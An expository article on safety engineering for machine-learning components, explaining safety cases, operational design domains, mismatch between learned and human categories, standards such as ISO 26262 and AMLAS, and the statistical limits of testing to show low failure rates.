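# Safety engineering for machine-learning systems whose categories differ from human ones

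## Safety cases, operating domains and learned categories

Safety engineering is the discipline of designing technical systems so that they do not injure people, and of showing this before anyone relies on them. Its methods were developed for machinery whose limits engineers can state plainly, such as a temperature, a load or a length of runway. Machine-learning components, which learn their behaviour from examples, now do some safety-related jobs, such as finding pedestrians in camera images or recommending treatment for sepsis. Engineers still use human terms such as "daylight", "light rain" and "adult patient" to describe where such a component may operate. But the component sorts its inputs by features it learned from data, which may not match those terms. Anyone arguing that the component is safe must therefore deal with both sets of categories, but can directly read only the human ones.

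### A part with a temperature rating

The basic terms are easiest to explain with a conventional part, such as the electronic controller of a pump that cools a large battery. In this invented example, the maker rates the controller for use between −20 °C and 70 °C. In bench tests, controllers of this design keep working up to 90 °C. Above that, solder joints start to fail and the pump may stop.

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, in this case a battery without cooling, which can catch fire. The safety margin is the distance that engineers keep between normal operation and the point at which harm becomes possible. Here, a temperature sensor on the board switches the battery off when the reading passes 70 °C, and harm becomes possible at 90 °C, so the margin is 20 degrees.

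The operational design domain (ODD) is the written description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The term comes from road vehicles. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard definition in that field, from the vehicle engineers' society SAE. It covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and road and traffic features that must be present or absent. For the pump controller, the description would be short enough to fit on a label, with a temperature range, a humidity limit and a supply voltage.

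A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Safety of Autonomy* that hazards depend heavily on the environment: a humanoid robot that helps in a retirement home may be physically identical to one in a factory and still present different hazards. For the controller, the argument might start with loss of cooling as the hazard and heat as one of its causes. Tests on a batch of controllers show that they work up to 90 °C. The sensor is accurate to one degree. Shutdown takes ten seconds, during which the board warms by at most two degrees. The battery is therefore off long before the controller can fail from heat. A critic can challenge any step, for example by asking how many controllers the maker tested or what happens when the sensor breaks.

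The argument is short because temperature defines the domain, physically causes the failure, and is what the sensor measures. The damage also grows steadily with heat, so tests at a few temperatures cover the ones in between. When the part leaves its domain, the sensor detects it. McDermid and colleagues include a separate phase for operation outside the domain in their method for autonomous systems, because they think it unrealistic to assume that such systems always stay inside.

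Regulators of road vehicles have started to rely on safety cases. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, two instruments that require manufacturers to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A structured safety case is central to both, according to a legal summary, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests (session reports attached to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*). One of the two instruments is still a draft, which the United Nations (2026) notified member states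 of on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

### How a model comes to have categories

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. To build a pedestrian detector, engineers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians. A program runs the model on these images, computes a penalty for every difference between its output and the marks, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the penalty. It repeats this until the penalty stops falling. These images are the training data. Engineers use a second set, the validation data, to compare versions of the model and choose settings. (In safety engineering, "validation" also means, more broadly, checking that a whole system suits its real purpose.) Engineers keep a third set, the test data, out of development so that the model's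 score on it estimates how well it will do on new inputs.

The reliability of that estimate depends on how well the sets are separated. Abrecht and colleagues, who work on automated driving at Bosch, point out that nearly identical frames of one video can end up in two sets, and that developers who run model after model against the same test set gradually let information from it influence their choices. One remedy is to divide the data by place, as the street-scene dataset Cityscapes does by assigning each city to only one set. Even when all three sets are perfectly separated, they are samples from the world and can differ from it systematically. McDermid and colleagues ask that verification data concentrate on realistic but hard cases, which helps with difficult inputs that somebody has anticipated.

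No one gives the model a definition of a pedestrian in this procedure. The model relies on features, which are internal quantities that rise when the input contains some pattern. Engineers wrote the feature detectors in older vision software by hand, but in a deep neural network, a model built from many layers of simple units, training produces the features. Abrecht and colleagues call these features mostly counterintuitive to humans, especially where the input is raw pixels. The features lead the model to treat certain inputs alike. A learned category is a group of inputs that a trained model treats alike, whether or not people have a word for it.

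Conventional systems also derive quantities that they do not sense directly. McDermid and colleagues mention the barometer, with which a system senses air pressure and derives altitude, correcting for air temperature and weather. An engineer can write that derivation down and check it, but there is no such formula for getting from pixels to "pedestrian". The domain description does not help, because it describes things in the world rather than sensor data. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the distribution of things in the ODD, which people describe by weather, road features and traffic participants, from the distribution of sensor data, the pixels or laser points that the model receives. People can describe an intersection by its lanes and traffic lights, then add illumination, colours and textures, but the combinations become practically infinite before the description reaches the level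 of pixels, so they cannot specify the sensor data this way.

Suppose a driving system's operational design domain permits light rain, and a rain gauge checks the limit. Falling drops may barely affect the camera model, while headlights reflected in wet asphalt affect it strongly, and those reflections can persist for an hour after the gauge reads zero. The quantity in the description, the quantity the sensor measures and the cause of failure are then three different things. A margin in millimetres of rain per hour therefore doesn't show how far the model is from failing.

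### Category mismatch

Category mismatch is the lack of a one-to-one correspondence between learned categories and human ones. It takes several forms.

A single human category may be spread over many internal features. A network might have one feature for walking legs, another for heads and shoulders and a third for pushchairs, but no single feature for "pedestrian". It would then represent wheelchair users, who activate few of these features, less definitely as pedestrians, even though the specification counts them as such. Abrecht and colleagues cite an analysis with computer-generated pedestrians in which the attributes of the figure strongly affected whether a detector found it.

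Conversely, one internal feature may serve several human categories. A hypothetical feature for thin upright shapes could help detect people, signposts and young trees. Real detectors also merge human categories in their outputs. Abrecht and colleagues note that many datasets were collected before electric scooters came onto the streets, and that a detector trained on such data would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. The model thus groups riders with pedestrians, whereas a driver would tell them apart at once, partly because riders travel much faster.

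Some features have no human name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second Go game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players. They suppose that the move followed a general pattern that people have yet to work out. The evidence from chess is firmer. Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can sometimes learn a category that has no name.

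A learned category that nearly matches a human one can mislead people more than one that obviously does not. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked the positive or negative tone of a text reasonably well, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word for it, because the familiar label encourages people to assume that it matches the human concept throughout.

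Hewitt and colleagues assume that human and machine concepts differ, but do not measure the difference. They reject the view that the two sets of concepts converge as models grow, arguing first that people will remain unable to reason about inputs crafted to fool models, and second that models with superhuman skill will have concepts that people lack. The second reason matters little for a pedestrian detector, which only has to see what an attentive driver sees, but the first matters more. A safety engineer does not need to resolve this dispute, because a safety case concerns one model in one domain, and that model could still have a mismatch that matters there even if concepts converge on average.

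### A mismatch is not the same as an error

A model can produce correct outputs despite a mismatch between its categories and human ones. For example, a detector that finds people by their walking legs will mark every person in a set of test images where everybody is walking. Errors can also have other causes. A network whose internal category matched "pedestrian" exactly would still miss a person hidden behind a parked van. Abrecht and colleagues make the related point that some cases, such as a heavily obscured pedestrian, may not be learnable from a single type of sensor.

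Not every wrong output creates a hazard. Abrecht and colleagues follow a causal chain from ISO 21448, an international standard on unsafe behaviour by road vehicles in which nothing has broken. The chain starts with a weakness in the network, which they trace to sources such as gaps in the training data. A triggering condition activates the weakness, and the network gives a wrong output, which may lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Their example is a kind of road sign that orders drivers to stop and that was absent from the training data. The car drives on if the network fails to detect the sign, but it still stops if the network misclassifies the sign as another that orders drivers to stop.

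Mismatch is one possible source of weakness at the start of this chain. It does harm only if an input falls under one of the two categories, learned or human, but not the other, and the rest of the vehicle fails to compensate for the error. This gives engineers some reason not to worry about mismatch in itself. It also means that a long run of correct outputs is weak evidence that the categories agree, since the run may contain no input on which they differ.

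### Where a mismatch can hide

Abrecht and colleagues compare three circles, an approach taken from earlier work on systems in open environments. The circles represent the intended behaviour (what people want from the system), the specified behaviour (what somebody wrote down) and the implemented behaviour (what the finished system does). For the pump controller the three nearly coincide, and where they differ, an engineer can correct the document or the part.

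For a neural network, the intention, specification and implementation differ for different reasons. The specification differs from the intention because nobody can describe an open road completely. The implementation differs from both because engineers do not write it directly, but choose the data, loss function and architecture. These choices do not fully determine the network, so two networks with the same score can have entirely different faults. Abrecht and colleagues add that testing has the same limit because it also depends on data.

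A detector might learn to recognise people partly by what they carry. In an experiment that Abrecht and colleagues cite, a network detected a person after researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey. A detector that relies on carried objects could score very well on streets full of bags and bicycles. Its outputs would lie inside the intended circle and satisfy the written requirement, so a tester who looks only at outputs would place it where all three circles overlap. The dependence on carried objects appears in no specification, and tests derived from the specification are unlikely to check for it.

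Poddey, Brade and colleagues had already worked out the most detailed version of this diagram in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019). Their circles are slightly different. They represent the acceptable solutions, what engineers expect of the system (including unwritten assumptions as well as the specification), and what the system actually does. The paper also adds a ring of "assumption monitors", checks that raise an alarm when reality departs from an assumption. A system can reach these combinations in operation:

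| Does the system behave as engineers expect? | Is the behaviour acceptable? | Does a monitor cover the deviation? | What reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not needed | There is no problem |
| Yes | No | Not needed | Tests based on the engineers' expectations |
| No | Yes, by chance | Yes | The monitor |
| No | No | Yes | The monitor, possibly before any harm |
| No | Yes, by chance | No | Nothing; tests may seem to confirm the expectation |
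| No | No | No | Serious harm |

The detector that relies on carried objects sits in the fifth row. Poddey and colleagues call the danger there a misleading argument. Engineers derive their tests and interpret the results using the same simplified picture of the world that went into the design, so a test can pass while the belief behind it is false. They consider this much worse than missing evidence, which leaves a visible gap in the safety case. A system can also move unnoticed from the fifth row to the sixth when the limits of what society accepts change. A change in the inputs could have the same effect, for instance if the car moves to a district where people walk empty-handed.

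Their remedy is to keep monitors outside the engineers' model of the system, so that the monitors don't miss the same failures as the model. The temperature sensor on the pump controller meets this condition because it responds to heat regardless of what the designers believed about solder. A monitor that detects rain, fog and darkness meets it only partly, because it is separate hardware or software but its categories come from the same human vocabulary as the tests.

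Both versions of the diagram are conceptual and come from engineers at Bosch. They show where a mismatch could go unnoticed, but not how often this happens.

### The question for the safety engineer

There is a reasonable case for safety engineers often disregarding the mismatch between a system's categories and human ones. Safety depends on what a system does, and engineers have always accepted parts whose inner workings they understood only roughly, provided the tests were good. In practice, many engineers set the mismatch aside once they are satisfied that the training and test data represent the intended use well enough to support a safety claim, a property called data adequacy. Some go further and treat the training data as the specification.

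People usually judge whether a dataset is adequate in human categories too, counting hours of rain, night scenes and wheelchair users. A dataset can meet every such quota and still contain almost nobody who walks empty-handed, if nobody thought to count them. Whether the mismatch between human and learned categories is harmless depends on two things that the quotas do not establish: whether the data covers the distinctions the model actually uses, and whether something outside the model would detect when inputs in service no longer resemble that data.

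## What standards ask for and what engineers report doing

Safety engineers began judging components by their data only fairly recently. The established method is to specify what a component must do and then check the component against that specification. In road vehicles, the main standard for this is ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers who follow it analyse the hazards, set a safety goal for each one, and refine the goals step by step into software requirements. They then write and test the code, checking each step against the one before. This process is called the V model because diagrams show specification and design going down one arm of a V and testing going up the other. Each requirement has an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, that sets how much rigour it needs, with D for the highest risk.

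### Why "pedestrian" has no complete specification

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined what happens to this scheme when one component is a trained model. The downward arm of the V works only if engineers have fully specified the component, so that they can verify each refinement against its specification. Salay and colleagues credit this observation to Spanfelner and others, and note that aerospace engineers make the same assumption. Without a full specification, nobody can trace the finished software back to the hazards it is supposed to prevent.

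A pedestrian detector breaks this chain near the top. Its high-level requirement, to identify the pedestrians the vehicle must avoid, is clear and traces directly to a hazard, but it is hard to refine. A car in a human world has to perceive human categories, and there is evidence that rules capture such categories only in part and that people also need examples to convey them. Salay and colleagues conclude that functions that rely on these categories may require machine learning, and that the standard should no longer demand a complete specification for them.

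This argument is only about the human category, so nobody could write the specification even for a network whose internal category matched "pedestrian" exactly. A missing specification and a category mismatch are therefore separate problems, but the first makes the second harder to find because engineers have no complete specification to compare the model with.

Salay and colleagues recommend partial specifications where possible. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, engineers can discard any pedestrian detection above that height. This rule works regardless of which features the network uses, but it removes only some false detections and can't help detect a person the network misses. For high-risk functions, they also recommend redundant recognisers built from different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them reveals a possible error.

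They advise against end-to-end driving models, in which one trained network turns sensor input into a planned path without separately engineered stages. (Their example went from raw sensor data to steering commands.) ISO 26262 presupposes a stable hierarchy of components that people can examine one at a time. An analyst might identify parts with distinct functions inside a trained network, but those parts can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain it on slightly different data. Anyone who had mapped learned categories onto human ones would have to recheck the mapping after each retraining.

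### How many of the standard's methods still work

A year later, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how much of the standard a learned component puts out of reach. They identified two obstacles. Engineers lack a specification of what the component should do, and they cannot interpret how it does it. The authors went through the verification methods in ISO 26262 (such as inspections and walkthroughs, in which people examine the design) and the testing methods, and asked which ones remain usable under each obstacle. For an integrity level *a*, the score is

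S(*a*) = Σ C(*m*) · R(*m*, *a*) / Σ R(*m*, *a*)

where the sums run over all methods *m* of one type. C(*m*) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 otherwise. R(*m*, *a*) is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that level and 1 if it merely recommends it. The averages over the four levels are:

| Situation | Usable verification methods | Usable testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
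| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

Both obstacles apply to a deep network for recognising pedestrians, so engineers lose every method that either one rules out. That leaves at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods, which means they have to rely mostly on testing. These percentages count recommended methods, not the faults those methods would catch, so they do not measure how much less safe the result is.

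Walking through the logic of a classifier, one of the lost methods, would be especially useful against a category mismatch, but it only works if the reviewer can read that logic. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a person doing this for a pedestrian classifier could spot bad reasoning without any specification, because everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians. For example, a reviewer would object at once to logic that classified something as a person because of a handbag.

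### Data in place of a specification

In 2017, Salay and colleagues had already described how data might fill the gap. Engineers can write detailed requirements for the training, validation and test sets and then verify the collected data against them. They can't show that the data is complete, but they can use coverage as a surrogate, as software testers do when they design test sets. According to the 2018 paper, however, a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because it contains only the cases that somebody collected, while a specification covers a potentially infinite number of cases. Training doesn't count as verification either, because the trained model agrees with its training set more or less by construction.

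*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), whose first author worked at Denso, a large supplier of car parts, takes the substitution further. It proposes treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Engineers would first decide what the test data must contain, based on where the system will operate, and then build training data that makes the model perform well on it. The order matters because developers commonly collect one body of data and split it, so they either don't know how closely it matches what the system will meet on the road or implicitly assume that the match is close.

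The paper includes a small worked example with five tables. One specifies the environment, with 40% of the test data coming from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. The other four each specify the required performance for one combination of weather and time of day. The model must correctly classify 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles during the day, and 85% of both at night. Pedestrians get priority on fine days because many people are out walking.

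This improves on an unexamined split because a customer and a supplier can argue about these numbers before anyone trains a model. But every heading in the tables is a human category. Suppose the fine-day test images show 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 20 use wheelchairs, and the model takes all 20 for vehicles while classifying everyone else correctly. It scores 98% and passes comfortably. An engineer could add a separate line for wheelchair users, but only after thinking of them. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest drawing on CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of 1,469 hazards for computer vision. That would help engineers cover more cases, but only cases somebody has already thought of.

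### AMLAS, from hazards to deployment

The most fully worked-out method for building a safety case around data is AMLAS, a six-stage process from the University of York that runs alongside the development of a learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) present it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. At each stage, engineers produce evidence and fit it into a template for part of the safety argument. The running example is an illustrative detector, not a real product, that has to find stop signs in video from a car's camera. It shows what Paterson and colleagues regard as a good requirement.

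In the first stage, engineers define the scope and take the component's safety requirements from the analysis of the whole vehicle. They might ask how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable compared with a careful human driver, how many signs the car will pass, and how far away it must see one to stop comfortably. This produces three requirements, SR1 to SR3 in the table below. In the second stage, they translate these into requirements they can check on a model (MLR1 and MLR2), and in the third, into requirements on the data (DR1 to DR5).

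| Requirement in the stop-sign example | Terms in which it is stated |
|---|---|
| SR1: detect any stop sign on the planned path, in the right place, in 95% of frames within 80 metres | Human: signs and distances |
| SR2: less than a 1% chance per frame of reporting a stop sign where there is none | Human: signs |
| SR3: place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position | Human: distances |
| MLR1: mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs | The model's outputs, scored against human labels |
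| MLR2: the same score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage | Human: conditions on the road |
| DR1: images sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera | Sensor data |
| DR2: only signs found on UK roads | Human: traffic signs |
| DR3: each marked box encloses the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Human: labelling rules |
| DR4: equally many samples of each sign in the Highway Code | Human: traffic signs |
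| DR5: samples for every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | Human: conditions on the road |

None of the ten requirements refers to what the model has learned, though two of them, DR1 and MLR1, do not rely on human vocabulary. DR1 concerns images as the model receives them, but the evidence for it is that the camera used for the data and the one on the vehicle have the same resolution and perform comparably. MLR1 concerns the model's output, measured by mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes.

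Paterson and colleagues are careful about the translation into MLR1. The score measures position by how far the predicted box overlaps the labelled one, whereas SR3 is in metres, so engineers have to work out distances from the images and show that a detector within the score limit also meets the limit in metres. A single average over the test images also can't distinguish occasional misses from repeated misses of the same signs, which matters for mismatch. The detector sees each sign in many frames, so an occasional miss is harmless. If misses were independent, a detector that finds signs in 95% of frames would miss a given sign in three successive frames about once in 8,000 tries. But a detector that always misses one sign in 20, perhaps because those signs carry stickers and fall outside its learned category, also finds signs in about 95% of all frames, and the car drives past those signs.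 SR1 rules this out if it applies to each sign separately.

#### The data stage

AMLAS requires data to be relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between classes, and complete with respect to the listed conditions. Completeness is the most demanding criterion. The stop-sign example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations before engineers strike out impossible ones. Ten images of each would mean over 17,000 images of stop signs alone. AMLAS acknowledges that the number of combinations becomes large in open environments.

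The example also shows engineers repairing data. They find too few images with heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones, and too few warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so they merge these signs into a single class. Merging is harmless if the car should respond to all of the signs in the same way, but the labels no longer record a distinction that drivers make, and the decision shows up only as an improvement in class balance. The model may also respond differently to synthetic rain than to real rain, and a person who recognises both as rain cannot tell whether it does by looking at the pictures.

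#### Training, verification and deployment

In the fourth stage, developers train many candidate models, which differ because training involves chance. They choose the one with the best trade-off between missed and falsely reported signs. Training may start from a network that was trained for an autonomous truck. The suggested justification is that the features of the driving scene are similar for the truck and the car, so the weights learned for one should be close to those needed for the other. This inference from similar scenes to similar weights is the closest the example comes to an argument about what the model has learned.

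In the fifth stage, a verification team tests the model on separate data, weighted towards hard cases, as McDermid and colleagues also ask. These include combinations that human drivers or earlier autonomous systems found difficult. Failures of earlier systems can reveal difficulties that no human driver would have. The team can also measure a kind of safety margin by adding more and more simulated fog to the test images until the detector falls below the required score. In the illustration, this happens at 0.5 on the fog model's scale. If the fog in normal operation stays below that level, the team can argue that the detector is robust enough, though the margin applies only to fog as the simulation represents it. Mathematical proof can supplement tests for some properties of smaller networks, but current techniques don't scale to many industrial networks.

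The sixth stage covers deployment and operation. Engineers check that the model still works on the vehicle's own computer and set up monitors to detect when it leaves its safe scope. Paterson and colleagues want these monitors aligned with the description of the operating environment. The monitors would then rely on the human vocabulary again, where a check independent of it would be most valuable.

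AMLAS gives engineers a thorough way to argue that data covers the conditions people have listed, but it has no step for checking whether the model divides its inputs along the same lines. Engineers could include such a check in the verification evidence. Paterson and colleagues themselves list justifying the data criteria from a safety perspective as an open question.

### Other standards for vehicles and aircraft

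ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers unsafe behaviour in vehicles where nothing has broken, including a detector that misses a person because it learned an odd category. Salay and Czarnecki assessed an earlier draft in 2018 and found that it dealt with performance limits through scenarios and whole-vehicle tests, but set no requirements for developing the software. Under this approach, engineers can discover a mismatch between learned and human categories by its effects, if someone designs a scenario that triggers it or a test vehicle happens to encounter one.

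ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, followed in 2024. Paterson and colleagues list it among the guidance that AMLAS has supported, which suggests the York approach to data has some influence on industry practice.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) places ISO 26262 in a family of standards that adapt general rules for safety-related electronics to particular sectors. DO-178C is the counterpart for aviation software. Many current standards do not directly consider machine learning, and some forbid certain uses of it. The organisations behind them are only beginning to write rules for it. One cause is that methods for preventing faults in conventional software start from a specification, but learned components are not built from one.

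### Two gaps in a nuclear safety case

The clearest statement of the problem for a regulator is *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, a report by the safety consultancy Adelard. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees nuclear safety in Britain, commissioned it to help decide how nuclear plants could use AI safely. Adelard completed the report in March 2026, and it is advisory, not binding.

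The consultancy Adelard, like Salay and Czarnecki, starts from the difficulty of stating the correct behaviour for every possible input. If somebody could do that, they could probably program the function without AI. Designers therefore write a general requirement, such as identifying humans in an image, and collect examples that meet it. In Adelard's view, the training data "provides the specification of the AI system". Adelard expects this specification to be inconsistent in places with the requirement as the designer understands it.

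There is a second gap between the data and the finished model. In conventional software, engineers can trace a design decision to the behaviour it produces, but Adelard, a consultancy, considers this infeasible for complex learned models. Engineers who find an error can change the data or the algorithm and retrain, but they cannot predict the result, and the change affects the model's behaviour on all inputs, including those it previously handled well. Adelard avoids the word "fault" for such components because they have no engineered design in which to locate one. It uses "error" for any behaviour that departs from what the designers intended.

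The distinction between these gaps matters for the common practice of relying on data adequacy. A good argument about data helps close the gap between the requirement and the data, but learned categories form in the gap between the data and the model, where even perfect data allows more than one outcome. Adelard gives the example of a system that should find anomalies in X-ray images but learns to recognise the name of the hospital that most of the positive cases came from, which could happen even if every label in the dataset were correct.

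In British nuclear regulation, the justification of a computer-based system has two parts. Production excellence means showing that the developers followed good practice at every step from specification to commissioning. Independent confidence-building measures are a separate assessment of the finished system. Good practice is hard to define for a learned component, and following it is unlikely to remove errors the way it does for conventional software. Independent assessors can often do little with a trained model except test it from the outside.

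Adelard also doubts that such tests can be complete. Testers of ordinary software concentrate on boundary values because they can predict the behaviour in between, but learned models can fail far from any boundary that a person would think of testing. Test data taken from the same collection as the training data will not reveal a systematic deficiency in that collection. For example, a fair number of X-rays from that one hospital would be in the test set too, and the model would score well on them.

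Adelard nevertheless recommends making the data a core part of the safety case. Engineers should show that the data is relevant, trustworthy and sufficient to cover the model's range of operation. The consultancy believes this can work because the nuclear industry already justifies claims from operating experience in a similar way, but it proposes further research into how to apply these principles. Most of the confidence, however, has to come from the surrounding system, which should tolerate, detect or correct the component's errors. Where possible, engineers should restrict the component's outputs to a range in which every output is safe. For example, an AI that can only fine-tune a control setting within safe limits won't cause harm however it sorts its inputs.

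This is a sound answer to category mismatch where a safe range exists, as it often does in plant optimisation. It is harder to apply to a pedestrian detector, since both braking and driving on can be dangerous. Adelard also gives a reason for caution about the redundant recognisers that Salay and colleagues recommend, which is that several AI systems can fail together if they share incomplete requirements or incorrect training data. Two detectors trained on different images would make the same mistake if the same people were missing from both sets.

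### Two professions with different habits

The National Academies' committee attributes part of the difficulty to differences between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers. Its main finding is that the two groups have different methods, standards and cultures, and little contact with each other. Safety engineers start from an operating environment and a list of possible harms. Machine-learning researchers tend to look for general solutions that work across many environments. They let the range of their training or test data implicitly define the environment.

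The two groups also differ on whether data or requirements come first. The National Academies describe the dominant approach in machine learning as starting with data already collected, often for another purpose. Safety engineers want to set requirements for data before anyone collects it. The committee sides with the safety engineers and proposes dividing the operating domain into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and specifying how much data each learned component needs for each scenario and along which dimensions that data must vary.

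Like Adelard, the committee holds that a learned component's data specifies how it should function, and that this specification will always be incomplete. It says the gaps are filled by assuming that an input between training examples should produce a response between the responses to those examples. But whether an input lies between others depends on which inputs count as close. Two photographs of a cyclist, one against a hedge and one against a white van, are close together for a person but may be far apart for a network that relies on the background. The smoothness assumption therefore requires some agreement between human and learned categories, at least where data is missing.

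The committee pays more attention to learned features than AMLAS does. It describes a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as critical evidence for bears. In its findings on engineering practice, it calls for tests to ensure that a component has not learned such spurious correlations, for example by changing the backgrounds of images or examining which parts of an image led to the output. Of the requirements in these documents, this one comes closest to being stated in terms of what the model has learned. Engineers have no routine way to meet it yet. The committee sees a need for better test data and explanation methods, and lists the lack of practical ways to prevent or detect such learning as a research gap.

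It also explains why a monitor for unfamiliar inputs can have the same problem. Networks learn only the features that their training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from known ones in a respect that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it as something familiar, in which case the monitor will not raise an alarm. Nobody can check before deployment whether the training data varied in every respect that will matter.

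The committee suggests having several teams write requirements independently and treating agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. This would catch one team's oversight, but it would be less effective against an omission that comes from the vocabulary all the teams share, as when none of them thinks of counting people who walk empty-handed.

### What people report from practice

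Accounts from people who have worked with these methods agree with the documents. Kuwajima and colleagues say that developers of in-vehicle systems collect test data with the operating environment in mind, but have no organised method for describing that environment and no widely accepted process for designing training data. Without these, developers must rely largely on judgement to decide whether a dataset is good enough.

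Paterson and colleagues summarise several applications of AMLAS. For a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, clinicians, developers and safety engineers together defined unsafe treatment scenarios, then examined how the model's outputs could contribute to those scenarios. The team working on automatic wildfire detection organised its safety argument around two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. Borg and colleagues, who applied the method to emergency braking for pedestrians, stressed the importance of context and of repeating the stages. In these summaries, the engineers reason from harm to output and from output to requirements and data, without discussing the categories inside the model.

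A system for diagnosing prostate cancer, now in clinical trials and clinical use, created a hazard during deployment that its design team had not identified. It correctly classified a case as cancer but marked too little of the tissue, so the team re-examined its hazard analysis. This does not prove a category mismatch, since a model can mark too little tissue for other reasons.

This evidence makes it likely that engineers commonly set the mismatch aside once they are satisfied with the data, but it does not show this directly. The National Academies offer a committee's judgement, and the AMLAS applications come from people who were trying out a particular method, so neither is a survey of ordinary practice. Direct evidence would require asking a range of engineers how they decide that a dataset is sufficient, and whether they have ever rejected a model with good scores because of the features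 it used. An omission from a document also does not prove that the work was not done, since a team may examine its model closely and leave this out of the safety case because no standard requires it.

Kuwajima and colleagues give one reason to think that some teams compare learned categories with human ones. They describe how a developer can display the parts of an image that a network focused on when it made a mistake, work out what went wrong, and collect more training data to correct it. If the network focused on an area that seems natural to a human, the developer may suspect that the label was wrong. But this method starts from an incorrect output, so a developer who used only this method would never examine the detector that finds everyone in the test images by their bags.

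## When good data makes the mismatch harmless, and when it does not

The best argument for ignoring category mismatch is statistical. Suppose engineers test a finished pedestrian detector on inputs drawn at random from the conditions in which the car will drive, and can reliably tell whether each output is right. The share of wrong outputs then estimates how often the detector will be wrong in use, whatever features it relies on. If it detects people by their bags, people without bags will appear in the sample about as often as they do on the road, and each one it misses will raise the measured error rate.

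### The zero-failure bound

Safety engineers often want to know what they can claim after a test with no failures at all. Let p be the probability that the model fails on one input and n the number of independent test inputs. Each input passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, engineers rule out every value of p that would have given such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains satisfies

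(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

At 95% confidence, 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. A claim of one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. The 95% confidence means that a model whose failure rate is above the bound would pass such a test less than one time in twenty, which is different from a 95% probability that this particular model meets the bound.

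The derivation holds regardless of how the model works internally, as long as the inputs are independent and come from the conditions of use in their real proportions, and the model doesn't change.

Independence is hard to achieve. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces three million frames in 83 hours, but if each encounter with a pedestrian lasts ten seconds, those frames show at most 30,000 encounters. Frames from one encounter tend to succeed or fail together, so the run supports a claim of about one failure in 10,000 encounters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision by a safety monitor as one trial, rather than each camera sample, and still regard independence as approximate at best.

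### How far testing can go

Three million independent, labelled trials are expensive but possible. Aviation requires far more. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. The average wait for the first failure would be over a million years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

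Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in service but can process test inputs quickly. With one input a day in service and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait falls to about 1.3 years. Engineers can also test a detector faster by running it on stored images. But somebody must determine whether each answer is correct, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the software. For a detector, collecting and labelling independent images would usually take far longer than processing them.

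Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They calculate that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that automated cars do no worse. This is the 3/n rule with each mile as a trial. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are common enough that a few million miles would be informative. Commercial fleets collect miles much faster than a hundred test cars, so their crash records can eventually provide evidence that testing before release cannot.

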